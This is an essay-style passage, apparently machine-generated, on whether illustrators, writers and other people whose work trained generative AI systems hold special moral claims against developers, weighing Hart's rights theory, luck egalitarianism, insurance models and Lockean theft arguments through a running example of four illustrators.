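# Do people whose work trained an AI system hold special claims against it?

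## Whose work trains AI systems, and what would a special claim be?

Generative AI systems write text, draw pictures, compose music and, increasingly, do office work on a computer. Companies build them by running very large collections of examples through a program and adjusting the program until it produces similar material on request. The examples come, directly or indirectly, from people such as novelists, illustrators, programmers, forum users, voice actors and clerks. Some of those people are now losing income to systems their work helped build.

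Machines have replaced workers for centuries, and most societies have some view of what displaced workers should get. It is an open question whether people whose work trained an AI system can ask for more than that, or for something different. Many artists call training on their work theft, while developers generally reply that the use is fair and serves the public. It is hard to judge between them without knowing what sort of claim is in dispute and who would hold it.

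A contributor is a person whose work, performance or recorded activity developers used to train an AI system. The developer is the company or group that trains and controls the system. The rightsholder owns the copyright in a work, and in commercial art and journalism is often a publisher or studio rather than the person who made it. Because nobody can collect a debt from software, a claim "against an AI system" means a claim against those who build it, own it or profit from it, or against the state that taxes them.

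### How work becomes training material

The largest stage of training is pretraining. A model is a long list of numbers that determine how a program responds to an input. For text, the developer cuts documents into tokens (words or fragments of words) and has the program predict each next token from the ones before it. The training software compares the prediction with the token the human author wrote, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right token more likely. It does this trillions of times. A common method for pictures adds random noise to a captioned image and trains the program to estimate the noise, so that it can later start from pure noise and a caption and produce a new picture. The finished system stores patterns rather than the original files, although some patterns are detailed enough to reproduce a particular work almost whole.

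Claude Opus 5, a model developed by Anthropic, was trained on more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, according to the company's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of copied web pages), Anthropic's own web crawler, commercially licensed datasets, private datasets from third parties, physical texts, and chats from users who allowed this use. An illustrator with 500 drawings among those images supplied at most one image in two million.

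Fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller, chosen set of data, can reverse those proportions. In 2022 a hobbyist fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download, on 32 pictures by the American illustrator Hollie Mengert, without asking her. Her work made up almost none of the original model's training data but all of the data that made the new version different.

Other material comes from people at work. In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI*). The company told staff that its models were good at coding but still struggled with ordinary tasks like using dropdown menus. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*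 quotes a memo in which Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described the longer-term aim of having AI agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review.

Developers also buy examples. A doctor writes a diagnostic question and ranks the model's answers against her clinical judgment, and the developer trains the model towards the answers she preferred. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work could now be training your replacement*, an academic's analysis for the Irish broadcaster, puts the number of such experts on one platform, Outlier, at more than 700,000. Medical projects there pay up to $120 an hour, and other vendors reportedly pay senior executives more than $500. Performers supply their faces, bodies and voices, which a studio scans or records to make a digital replica.

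### Who was asked, who was paid and who knew

These routes leave contributors in very different positions.

| Contributor | Did anyone ask them? | Did anyone pay them? | Did they know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and artists whose pages a crawler copied | No, though a website's owner could sometimes opt out | Usually not | Rarely at the time |
| People posting on social platforms | Only through the terms of service | No | Seldom |
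| Users of Anthropic's chatbot | Yes, through a setting | No | Yes, if they understood the setting |
| An artist whose work someone else fine-tuned on | Usually not | Usually not | Often only afterwards |
| Meta's monitored employees | No | Their salary | Yes |
| Experts hired to write examples | Yes | Yes, by the hour | Yes |
| Performers scanned under contract | Yes | Yes | Depends on how plainly the contract describes later uses |

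Being able to opt out is a poor substitute for being asked. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that it amounts to opt-in by default, since silence counts as a yes. The main tool for opting out is robots.txt, a convention from 1994 that lets a website's owner list the parts of the site crawlers should leave alone. An illustrator whose picture appears on a client's site or a fan's blog has no control over that file. Crawlers also ignore it. The same paper cites a finding that CommonPool, a large dataset of images and captions, contains hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices. The researchers work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns a great deal of music and film, so they have an interest here, but the point about who controls the file doesn't depend on that.

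Publishing work online may not amount to consent to AI training. The philosopher Kreuder (2023) argues in *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* that people who uploaded their work before generative AI was widely known could hardly have agreed to it, even tacitly. This argument is good for a drawing posted in 2015 but weaker for one posted this year, when working illustrators know about crawlers. Still, an illustrator who finds clients through an online portfolio can refuse only by giving up the portfolio, and agreement on those terms means little. The same is true of social media. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes platforms that train on their users' posts, or license them to AI firms, under consumer contracts that the users never negotiated.

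When AI companies pay people for training data, that data can include work by others who aren't paid for its use. According to RTÉ, OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors, through a data company called Handshake AI, to upload real files from their past and current jobs. A former colleague who built half of an uploaded spreadsheet gets none of the contractor's fee and probably never hears about it.

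Meta's employees are an unusual case because they knew their activity was being tracked and objected. More than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June Meta let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. It then halted the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could read the collected data, including private conversations. By mid-September Meta had not restarted it and had indicated that any new version would be optional. It also had not disclosed whether it ever trained a model on the logs, so these employees may not be contributors at all.

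That uncertainty is normal for people whose work came off the web. European Union law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, note that one stated purpose is to let people exercise their rights. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that none of the summaries mentioned a data source then at issue in a lawsuit. In a later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab had found 80 summaries and still complained of vagueness. Anthropic's summary describes the websites the company crawled only by category, such as "math sites". An illustrator reading it would learn that the model was trained on over a billion images,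 but not whether any were hers.

### General and special claims

In "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart draws the distinction that matters most here, between benefiting from a duty and holding a right to it. On his account, to have a right is to have "a moral justification for limiting the freedom of another", and the holder can insist on the duty or waive it. Suppose X promises Y to look after Y's elderly mother. The mother benefits, but the right belongs to Y, who alone can release X from the promise. The distinction is relevant to AI training because a publisher can sign a contract about an illustrator's pictures.

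Hart says general rights belong to everyone and hold against everyone, even people who have had no dealings with each other. His example is the right to say what one thinks. Special rights arise from a transaction or relationship between particular people and bind only them. *A Choice Theory of Rights* (2024), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, uses the example of a promise. If A promises B a pencil, B has a right to a pencil from A that nobody else has. Hart names several sources of special rights besides promises. One person can authorise another to act on their behalf. People who have accepted limits on their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise can demand the same restraint from those who benefited. Parents and children have rights against each other because of their relationship.

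A special claim, then, arises from a particular act, relationship or contribution, and other people in equal need lack it. This is close to the usual philosophical idea of a special obligation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* (2002) contrasts with the duties we owe to all persons simply as persons. The definition is wider than Hart's list. General claims are also wider here than Hart's general rights, which protect people only from interference. They include what someone can ask for as a member of society or as a person in need, such as support when out of work.

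Hired experts and scanned performers fit Hart's scheme easily because they made an agreement. Someone whose drawings a crawler copied fits badly, since she promised nothing, authorised nothing and received no promise. Hart thought that all special rights come from earlier voluntary actions. According to Pomona College's notes, he meant voluntary actions by the person whom the right binds, so she could still have a special right, because the developer chose to copy her drawings. Alternatively, the copying may have broken one of her general rights, which would give her a claim to repair that bystanders don't have. Either route needs an argument that the copying created a debt or did a wrong, which Hart's categories can't supply.

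They also don't settle what she could ask for. She might want a developer to seek her consent before training, or to credit her afterwards, as Kreuder wants for contributors. She might want a fee like the experts' hourly rate, or a share of the profits. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting 2025) proposes an exclusive right to license works for AI training, which would let copyright holders claim part of the revenue. She might want a veto, but Hutiri and colleagues point out that opting out does nothing about a model that already exists, and that later models train partly on the output of earlier ones, so nobody can trace the original work. Or she might want help with job retraining, which addresses the loss of a job and would be useless to a contributor who is doing fine.

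The developer is the obvious party to hold a claim against, but claims could also be made against users or the state. A client who asks an AI system for a book cover "in the style of" a named illustrator, and so avoids hiring her, is the person who took away the commission. The state can tax developers, fund support and decide what developers may copy. An argument may succeed against one of these parties and fail against the others. For example, someone who used a chatbot to plan a holiday has much less to answer for than the company that copied books to train it.

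### What ordinary automation leaves workers owed

The baseline for judging whether contributors can ask for anything extra is ordinary automation, which replaces workers with a machine that was not built from records of their output. The standard example is the handloom weavers of Britain. In the 1820s, roughly 240,000 of them worked in the cotton trade. Factory owners installed power looms, piece rates collapsed, and by 1850 only about 40,000 weavers remained. The weavers petitioned Parliament for a legal minimum rate, but the House of Commons rejected a bill to set one in 1835, and a royal commission also opposed fixing wages in its 1841 report. They were left with poor relief, on the same terms as any other pauper.

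Later governments became more generous. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act, largely to help workers displaced by machines. The common view today, at least in rich countries, is roughly that the former employer or the state should give a displaced worker notice, income support for a while and help in moving to other work. On this view, the machine's inventor and the customers who buy the cheaper cloth owe the worker nothing.

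Hart's paper gives a reason to think the inventor violates no one's rights. Two people walking down a street see a ten-dollar bill on the pavement and cannot tell whose it is. Neither has a duty to let the other pick it up, though each has a duty not to hit the other on the way. Economic competition works the same way, so a rival who takes your customers by fair means does not violate your rights. Hart did not think this made the outcome acceptable. He said it would be pure pedantry to tell starving people that they are nonetheless free, and he regarded poverty as a separate evil that calls for its own remedy.

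The distinction between the two sorts of machine isn't perfectly clear. According to RTÉ's analysis, Henry Ford's supervisors timed workers at the Highland Park plant to a tenth of a second in 1913, and engineers have long studied the people whose tasks they meant to mechanise. Anyone who holds that supplying the know-how creates a debt has to either accept that Ford's workers were owed one too or explain what changed when the record became detailed enough for software to learn the job from it.

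### Four illustrators

An example with four imaginary people who draw for a living makes the question clearer. A developer trained an image system on work by Ana and Chloe, but not on work by Ben or Dev. Ana and Ben have lost the same number of commissions to the system. Chloe and Dev have lost nothing, in Chloe's case perhaps because her clients want originals on paper.

Ben is in the same position as the handloom weaver. He and Ana are both owed whatever a worker displaced by ordinary automation is owed. An argument therefore supports a special claim only if it treats Ana or Chloe differently from Ben because of the training. Helping Ben but not Chloe because only Ben lost income doesn't count, since that only applies the baseline. An argument for a special claim might favour both Ana and Chloe, in which case contribution alone creates the claim and the lost commissions are irrelevant.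 Or it might favour Ana alone, in which case the claim requires both contribution and loss. A payment that also reaches Dev goes to everybody, so whatever its merits, it isn't a payment for having contributed.

Real cases are less clear-cut. Most illustrators with any presence online are probably in some training set, so it is hard to find someone like Ben, whose work was never used. He might be someone who only ever sold prints at fairs, but even he may have admirers who post drawings in his manner, from which the system can learn his style. Ana may be unable to prove that her drawings were used. She would also very likely have lost the same commissions if the developer had left them out, because the other billion images would have been enough to train the system.

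## Does bad luck give displaced workers a claim, whether or not their work was used?

Ana and Ben, the two imaginary illustrators, lost the same number of commissions to an image system trained on Ana's drawings but not on Ben's. Each had spent years learning a craft before a machine made it cheap, and neither had done anything foolish. Both would naturally complain of bad luck.

Luck egalitarians think bad luck is enough to ground a claim, because they hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Arneson (1999), one of the view's main defenders, describes its aim as removing, so far as possible, the effect on people's lives of bad luck they did nothing to bring on themselves. This seems to support claims by both Ana and Ben, but they chose to be illustrators, which may weaken those claims.

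### Brute luck and option luck

The view draws mostly on "Equality of Resources", a 1981 article by the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He imagined shipwreck survivors who divide up an empty island by auction, each with the same bidding power. *Dworkin's auction* (Heath 2004) argues that Dworkin misunderstood how such an auction works, but the part relevant to Ana and Ben comes after the auction. The survivors start out equal but become unequal, because some take risks that succeed and others fall ill. Dworkin asked which of these inequalities the group should correct.

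He answered by dividing luck into two kinds. Option luck is how deliberate gambles turn out, when a person accepts a risk she "should have anticipated and might have declined". All other luck is brute luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives winning with a lottery ticket as an example of option luck and going blind from a genetic condition as an example of brute luck.

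Dworkin thought the group should leave option luck alone. People who gamble and people who play safe want different lives, and those who play safe give up the chance to win. If winners had to share with losers, nobody could live as a gambler. Suppose instead that two people live in much the same way and one suddenly goes blind. Dworkin thought the group should help her, because she took no risk that the other refused, and neither of them needs to risk unaided blindness to live as they prefer. But if she could have bought insurance against blindness on reasonable terms and turned it down, her blindness is still brute luck while her poverty afterwards is option luck.

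Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, kept Dworkin's distinction but disagreed with him about what should be equalised. Dworkin wanted to equalise resources and hold people responsible for their tastes. Cohen thought people could be unlucky in their tastes too, and proposed equal access to "advantage", which includes welfare as well as resources. On Cohen's view, an illustrator who now packs boxes at the same wage may still have lost welfare, which counts as advantage.

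### Choosing a craft that a model then made cheap

Suppose Ana freely chose to start art school in 2008. A hard-nosed reader of Dworkin could say that she bet on future demand, as everyone does in choosing a career, and lost.

Ana could have avoided illustration, but she had to choose some occupation. The Stanford entry describes a farmer with two options, one with a 75% chance of losing the crop to cold and the other with a 70% chance of losing it to flood. Either way, he accepts a risk he could have declined, but his choice changes the odds by only five points, so most of the loss is brute luck. Ana's alternatives in 2008 included translation and programming, and AI systems went on to do a good deal of that work too.

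Knight, in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, adds that some gambles are ones no sensible person would refuse. For example, someone whose training and interests suit political philosophy may have to choose between a secure post in that field and an insecure job in sales. Taking the philosophy post is a gamble, since they may turn out to be bad at it, but reason requires taking it. In another example, two people can each have 100 units of advantage for certain, or take a gamble that yields 100 with a probability of 5% and 200 with a probability of 95%. The gamble can't leave them worse off than the safe option, so both take it, and one ends up with 200 and the other with 100. By Dworkin's definition this gap is option luck and should stand. But the two people made the same choice, and neither was looking for risk. A gifted eighteen-year-old choosing art school isn't in quite the same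 position, since a duller course might have paid more, but her choice is closer to theirs than to a bet in a casino.

People who studied automation professionally did not foresee this. Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, expected blue-collar workers to keep bearing most of the losses in the near future, with the routine parts of law and medicine to follow. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns listed artists and poets among those at risk in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, but by then ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E had already appeared. It would be harsh to expect more foresight from a school-leaver in 2008. The Stanford entry describes someone who cultivates a love of driving while petrol is cheap and then sees the price soar unpredictably. The entry calls this bad price luck, since she chose the hobby but not what it would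 cost her. Ana likewise chose her craft but not what it would later sell for.

Ana also couldn't have bought insurance. Insurers can cover house fires because houses mostly burn one at a time, but a new image system affects every illustrator in the same year. In many countries, state unemployment insurance doesn't cover freelancers either. Since nobody offered Ana a policy, she can't have gambled by refusing one. Her loss and Ben's both seem to be mostly brute luck.

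### Drawings posted in 2010

Ana put her portfolio online in 2010, and Ben never did. If posting it was a gamble, perhaps she should bear her losses from AI, while Ben should not have to bear his.

She could have anticipated that somebody would copy a picture without paying, but hardly that a company would use it, along with a billion others, to build a program that draws. That probably takes the case outside Dworkin's definition. A more basic problem with calling it a gamble is that the system would have been just as good without her drawings, so posting the portfolio didn't cause her loss and can't be a bet she lost.

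Even if an illustrator posts her work today knowing about crawlers, that knowledge doesn't affect her complaint about lost income.

The exception is someone like Hollie Mengert, whose pictures a hobbyist used for fine-tuning. Publishing exposed her to a cheap imitator of her particular style. But publishing wasn't much of a gamble, because nobody was warning illustrators about fine-tuning at the time. If the imitation made her lose more than other illustrators did, a luck egalitarian would give her more help, for the same reason that the state gives more to someone who loses a whole job than to someone who loses half of one.

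### How much should she have known?

The risk that AI would displace illustrators became foreseeable at some point between 2008 and now. Anyone who would compensate people for brute luck (misfortune they could not have anticipated) but not for option luck (the results of risks they could have anticipated and declined) has to pick the year that happened, then help the illustration students who enrolled just before it and refuse those who enrolled just after.

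Knight thinks this shows the line itself is a mistake. He imagines two people hit by meteorites while standing outside. One had a 0.00049 probability of being hit and the other 0.0005, and the threshold for foreseeability happens to fall between them, so one gets full compensation and the other none. He proposes that society neutralise option luck as well, by giving each person the expected value of her choices. If there isn't enough to give everyone that amount, each share shrinks by the same percentage.

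Suppose, using invented numbers, that an illustrator earns $35,000 a year if the craft survives and $15,000 if it collapses. A student who chose illustration in 2008 faced a 1% chance of collapse, so her expected income was $34,800 a year. A student who chose it in 2025 faced a 60% chance, so hers was $23,000. Both now earn $15,000. Knight's rule would raise the older one to $34,800 and the younger one to $23,000. A rule with a cut-off year would raise the older one to $35,000 and leave the younger one at $15,000.

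Knight admits that his view looks odd when two people bet a lot of money against each other for fun. Most of us would let the winner keep the money. He thinks this reaction has little to do with equality and comes from concern for people's welfare in general, which tends to rise when they are free to take risks. Some readers will find this explanation too convenient. His rule would also tax the illustrator whose picture book unexpectedly sold a million copies. For careers, though, his rule seems better than a cut-off, because almost everyone has to choose a career and people learn about the risks gradually. Cohen leaned the same way, at least on information, holding that the more a person knew, the less cause she has to complain.

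Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher, would say that the whole exercise is mistaken, because it has an official working out what Ana ought to have known at eighteen. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she compares the luck egalitarians' welfare state to a giant insurance company and accuses them of failing to treat citizens with equal respect. She argues that they abandon people who brought their troubles on themselves, which would include the art student of 2025 who ignored every warning, unless they paternalistically force such people to insure themselves. They also give help on the grounds that recipients are inferior to others, so it comes with contemptuous pity, and they invite demeaning judgments about how responsibly people have lived.

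Anderson would have the state guarantee every law-abiding citizen, at all times, what she needs to live as a free and equal member of society. The careless student would get the same guarantee as Ana. It covers a limited range of goods, so it would protect both of them from destitution but would not restore anyone's old income.

Knight, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, replies that Anderson overlooks moderate versions of the view, which need not abandon the careless, and exaggerates its commitment to unregulated markets. The Stanford entry adds that luck egalitarians can value equal respect alongside fair shares. For instance, they can decline to collect humiliating information because collecting it makes badly off people worse off. The entry also objects that once everybody has reached Anderson's guaranteed level, equality gives her no reason to prefer helping the worse off over helping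 the best off. Many illustrators will fall from a decent income to a poor one without dropping below what a citizen needs to take part in society. Anderson would have little to offer them, which seems a real weakness. Still, she is right that nobody should have to prove to an official that their career choice was sensible.

### What people would have insured against

A government can avoid judging each claimant by asking what insurance people in general would have bought. In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, Parr (2022) applies this idea, from Dworkin, to workers displaced by machines.

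Parr wants an argument that citizens with very different values could accept. He thinks the state shouldn't subsidise jobs on the ground that a working life is better than a life of leisure, because reasonable people disagree about that. He first considers John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls measured advantage by things everyone can be assumed to want, including income and positions of responsibility. Workers who are made redundant lose both, so the principle seems to apply to them.

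But suppose a government can afford either more retraining, which gives people a route back to positions of responsibility, or higher unemployment benefits, which give them income. To know which does more for the worst off, the government needs a way to weigh the two goods against each other. Rawls doesn't supply one, and better statistics wouldn't either. The philosopher Martin O'Neill suggests leaving the weighting to democratic decision. Parr has some sympathy with this but points out that voters sometimes misread complicated evidence, and he finds it hard to believe that the demands of justice change with their mistakes. The weighting could instead depend on how they would vote if they reasoned without such errors, but he says this is nearly his own view.

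He thinks people should have at least the opportunities they would have had with access to a fair insurance market. In such a market everyone has the same sum to spend on insurance, and every firm offers everyone the same policies on the same terms, in language they can understand. People know the average risk of a misfortune but not their own risk. Buyers and sellers know what the policies cost and what they achieve. No real market is like this, so the government estimates what a typical person would buy, collects the premium through taxes and provides the cover.

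Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 1,000 workers and machines will push 50 of them out of their trades over the next five years. Each of the 50 will earn $15,000 a year from casual work. A policy worth $40,000 per claimant costs $2 million in all, or $2,000 per worker. Now suppose 100 of the workers are illustrators, who will account for 40 of the 50 losses. An ordinary insurer who knew this would charge each illustrator $16,000 and everybody else about $444. In the fair market, nobody knows whether they will be an illustrator, so everyone pays $2,000.

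The $40,000 could pay a worker $8,000 a year for five years. Or it could pay the same amount for two years and cover $24,000 of retraining and help finding a job, after which a successful trainee earns $34,000 a year.

| | Cash only | Retraining with some cash |
|---|---|---|
| Income in years 1 and 2 | $23,000 a year | $23,000 a year |
| Income in years 3 to 5 | $23,000 a year | $34,000 a year with a new job, $15,000 without |
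| Average five-year total if 60% find new jobs | $115,000 | $125,200 |
| Average five-year total if 30% find new jobs | $115,000 | $108,100 |

On money alone, retraining is the better choice if more than about 42% of trainees find new jobs. But Parr thinks nearly everyone also values work for the chance to become good at something, for the company of colleagues and for social standing, none of which cash replaces. So people might choose retraining even at a 30% success rate and accept the $6,900 average loss. Beyond unemployment benefits, he expects them to favour both retraining and wider economic measures that create jobs for people with the new skills. A course is of little use if the trade has no vacancies. He leaves open the empirical question of how well such policies work, and on my invented figures the choice depends on the answer.

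Althorpe and Finneron-Burns would disagree with part of this. They argue that, with a guaranteed income and enough free time, people could get income, excellence, community and meaning outside work. But their argument concerns a future in which machines do most work. An illustrator who loses her trade while her friends still have theirs will find colleagues and standing harder to replace than she would in that future, so Parr's view is more convincing for now.

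Parr doubts that people would choose to tax automation to slow it down, because they would lose the cheaper goods and more pleasant jobs that machines can bring. He makes an exception for automation far faster than the pace he saw. He wrote months before Stable Diffusion came out, and the exception deserves more weight today than he gave it.

A teaching note from Pomona College questions how a hypothetical insurance policy could turn bad brute luck into option luck if nobody actually bought it. It can't, and the imaginary purchase is better read as a guide to how much help the government should give and in what form, assuming the bad luck already calls for some.

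Parr treats automation as brute luck largely because he expects it to hit low- and medium-skilled workers hardest, and skills depend heavily on native talent, family and schooling. Ana is highly skilled, so she has to rely on the points about foresight and missing insurance instead.

### Equal help, paid for by everyone

Parr doesn't assume that technological unemployment is morally special. His reasoning would also cover someone who lost her job in a recession or to foreign competition. Help under the policy doesn't depend on whether the machine learned from the claimant's drawings, so Ana and Ben get the same help. Chloe, whose drawings also trained the system, gets none because she kept all her clients and so suffered no loss.

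People in the fair market might conceivably buy extra cover against being replaced by a machine built from their own work. If most of them feared that more than losing a job in the ordinary way, Ana would collect more than Ben. But they would need a reason for the greater fear, and the insurance model doesn't provide one. Ben's taxes would also help pay for her larger payout.

Neither view of bad luck discussed here gives the developer a special duty to displaced workers. *Rethinking Compensation for Bad Luck* (Rodgers 2022) contrasts two situations. If Gerald steals Bob's television, Gerald owes Bob a television. If one islander has rocky soil and another has fertile soil, neither has robbed the other. Arneson thinks the islander with fertile soil must still help, simply because he is better off and able to. Rodgers thinks luck egalitarians are too quick to redistribute and should focus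 more on systems that let the unlucky recover by their own efforts. On either approach, the duty falls on people able to help or on the society that sets the rules.

One needn't be a luck egalitarian to accept a duty of this kind. Nye argues that Rawlsians must support displaced workers because those workers are among the least advantaged. People with more moderate views accept that the state may compel someone to prevent a terrible harm when doing so is only a trivial burden, as when a bystander could save a drowning child by getting his feet wet. Taxing the rich a little to prevent destitution is similar, Nye thinks. He also argues that libertarians, who regard most taxation as theft, should support restitution for workers because governments spent workers' taxes on AI research. This argument does rest on something workers supplied, but that was tax money, which Ben supplied too.

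The developer's profits might still seem to matter, because luck can also be good. Anderson describes luck egalitarians as taking compensation only from the part of other people's good fortune that they don't deserve. Developers were lucky that an enormous archive of human work was on the web just as computers became powerful enough to learn from it. They also had skill, and their investors took risks that might have ended in bankruptcy. Dworkin would let them keep whatever part of the profits came from a gamble that paid off.

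Knight's view would allow a larger tax. In one of his cases, two people each set out to invent something, with a 5% chance of getting 100, a 90% chance of getting 200 and a 5% chance of getting 400. One of them gets 400 because of a craze that nobody could have foreseen. The expected value was 205 for both, so Knight thinks both should end up with the same amount. By that standard, a government could tax away whatever a developer gained beyond what it could reasonably have expected at the outset. But it could do the same to a company that struck oil, and the money would go to everyone with a claim of bad luck, so Ana would have no more right to it than Ben or a redundant steelworker.

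### Is being used without consent a kind of bad luck?

Ana may feel that this leaves out the worst part, that a company took her drawings without asking. This didn't happen to Ben, so it seems natural to say she was unlucky twice.

If Gerald steals Bob's television, Bob has had bad luck in the ordinary sense. If Bob is poor, society may help him replace it, as it would if lightning had destroyed it. But Bob also has a claim against Gerald because of what Gerald did, and he would have it even if he were rich and didn't miss the television. Unconsented training could work the same way, giving both Ana and Chloe a claim against the developer that doesn't depend on how badly off they are.

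The copying would count as additional brute bad luck for Ana only if it left her worse off than Ben, and in the example it did not, because they lost the same commissions. A luck egalitarian who wants to give her more must find some further disadvantage in the copying itself, perhaps distress. But an illustrator who wrongly believes that the developer used her work could be more distressed than Ana, and it seems wrong for that illustrator to have the stronger claim.

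Cohen defined brute luck and exploitation separately because either can occur without the other, and he thought egalitarians should oppose both. A person suffers brute luck when her bad luck doesn't come from a risk she could have avoided. She is exploited when someone takes unfair advantage of her. The Stanford entry describes a case of exploitation without brute luck. Two people can each cooperate or cheat, and one cooperates because she doesn't want to exploit the other, knowing that he may cheat. He does, and she ends up worse off. She took a calculated risk, so her loss is option luck rather than brute luck, but the inequality still seems unjust. An illustrator who shares her work freely today, knowing that a company may train on it, could make a similar complaint.

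The cheat's gain is unjust because he took an unfair advantage, and the theory of luck has no test for that. Ana would have to show that the developer took something it had no right to take, or kept something that should have come to her. The most direct way would be to establish that the drawings, or whatever the system learned from them, belonged to her.

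## Does training take something that belongs to the author?

Ana owns the copyright in her drawings, unless she has sold it to a publisher. If the developer had printed them on mugs, it would owe her money. Instead, it downloaded the files, used them to adjust the numbers in a model, and kept the numbers. Whether this took anything of hers depends on what her ownership covers.

At art school, Ana spent years studying how other illustrators drew hands and lit faces, and she asked none of them for permission. If illustrators owned whatever others learned from their pictures, she would have wronged hundreds of people before selling her first drawing. But if ownership covers only copying, and the model keeps patterns rather than pictures, the developer seems to have done no more than she did. Anyone who calls training theft needs to identify a right that the developer violates and art students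 don't.

The essay *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (2025) denies that training takes anything that belongs to artists, though its author thinks they are right to fear replacement. Copyright reserves a short list of acts to the author, chiefly reproduction, and leaves everyone free to do anything else with a work they can lawfully see. Learning isn't on the list, and nobody can show the public a picture while withholding permission to learn from it. If every influence needed a licence, only large companies could manage the paperwork. This argument protects AI developers only if training is more like looking at a work and analysing it than like copying it.

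### Goetze on stolen labour

In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze looks for a meaning of "theft" that makes the protesting artists' accusation true. Goetze points out that training can't literally be a heist, because the artists still have their pictures. Models sometimes reproduce a training image almost whole, and a user could pass it off as their own work, but this is too uncommon to be the main complaint. Imitation of style comes closer. Users of Stable Diffusion found that adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to a prompt gave them better fantasy scenes, and Rutkowski says interest in his commissions fell. But human beginners also imitate artists they admire, so a defender could say that such imitation shows only that some people misuse the tool.

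Goetze settles on theft of labour. One digital artist compared training to sending robots into a farmer's field to harvest the wheat without asking and deliver it to bakers. To explain what is wrong with that, Goetze uses John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who derived property from work. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People own themselves, so they own their labour.
2. Someone who mixes her labour with materials she is entitled to use owns the result.
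3. Artists mix their labour with things anyone may use, such as ideas, stories, techniques and works in the public domain.
4. So artists own the works they make.
5. Using what someone else owns without her consent, when the use requires consent, is theft.
6. Training on a work requires the artist's consent, and developers didn't get it.
7. So developers who train on artists' work without consent commit theft.

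Philosophers have long objected to the second step. Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea owns the sea or has just wasted some tomato juice. Mazzi's *Post-Human Creativity and the Evaluation of Intellectual Property Justifications* reports another objection from the legal scholar Peter Drahos, that using Locke to justify property in ideas may turn knowledge into a commodity, against Locke's own concern that people leave enough for others. Goetze assumes that the theory can be repaired, which seems fair, since nearly everyone agrees that artists own their works on some ground.

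The sixth step is much harder to defend, because artists use one another's work all the time without asking. Goetze recognizes that if borrowing without consent is theft, then most art is theft, and if it isn't, then training isn't either. To avoid this dilemma, Goetze proposes two morally relevant differences between a developer and an art student.

One difference between artists learning from each other's work and companies training AI on it is what the artists expected. Artists who share their work know that other artists will learn from it, and generally think this is good. They had no such understanding with companies collecting pictures by the billion. People don't need to ask permission for a use that an accepted practice already covers, but otherwise they do. Goetze compares these artists to people who gave Facebook or LinkedIn their personal details to keep up with friends and colleagues.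 The companies then used those details to target advertising.

This is a good reason to think that developers wronged the artists whose work they took before anyone had heard of image generators. It is a weaker reason to call the wrong theft. If a company wrongs someone by using the name of her school for advertising, Locke's labour theory can't explain why, because the name isn't a product of her labour. The company wrongs her because she shared the name on one understanding and it used the name on another. That could be the whole of Ana's complaint too, and she wouldn't need to own anything the model learned. But if the wrong lies only in breaking an accepted practice, developers could make training permissible by doing it for so long that everyone came to expect it, and it would be strange if they could acquire a right that way.

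The other difference is speed and scale. Locke let people take things from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Studying pictures doesn't use them up, so the condition doesn't strictly apply, but Goetze thinks image generators break its spirit by "suffocating the competition". A human artist works slowly from a few references at a time, while a generator draws on its entire training set and finishes in seconds, so work and income move from badly paid artists to rich companies. Goetze also borrows from John Rawls's theory of justice to count the harm to artists' self-respect when companies repeatedly disregard their wishes. Goetze thinks royalties wouldn't fix this because artists would still have lost the opportunities.

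But Ben has lost the same opportunities, even though nobody used his drawings. A system trained entirely on licensed photographs and paintings by long-dead artists could take his and Ana's clients just as quickly. Speed and scale may explain why this displacement is worse than earlier kinds, but they give Ana no claim that Ben lacks. Of Goetze's two differences, only the one about consent distinguishes Ana's case from Ben's.

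### Shoemaker's reply

Eric Shoemaker's "Is AI Art Theft?" (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. Shoemaker imagines David Davidson, a digital artist whose fans start using Midjourney, an image generator, to make pictures in his style. Davidson complains that he is losing business, that Midjourney is free-riding on years of his work, and that he no longer controls what appears in his style, which might soon include posters for causes he detests. Shoemaker takes these complaints seriously but doesn't think copyright should remedy any of them.

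On lost business, he says that copyright was never meant to protect people from better machines, and that artists don't deserve such protection more than weavers did. This position was safer in 2024. Geddes (2026), in *The New Art Forgers*, describes how the US Copyright Office and a federal judge have since suggested that training may infringe copyright when the outputs dilute the market for similar works, even if no output resembles a particular original. A theory like that would let Ana, but not Ben, sue over lost sales, though its supporters would need to explain why only she is protected from competition that hurts them equally.

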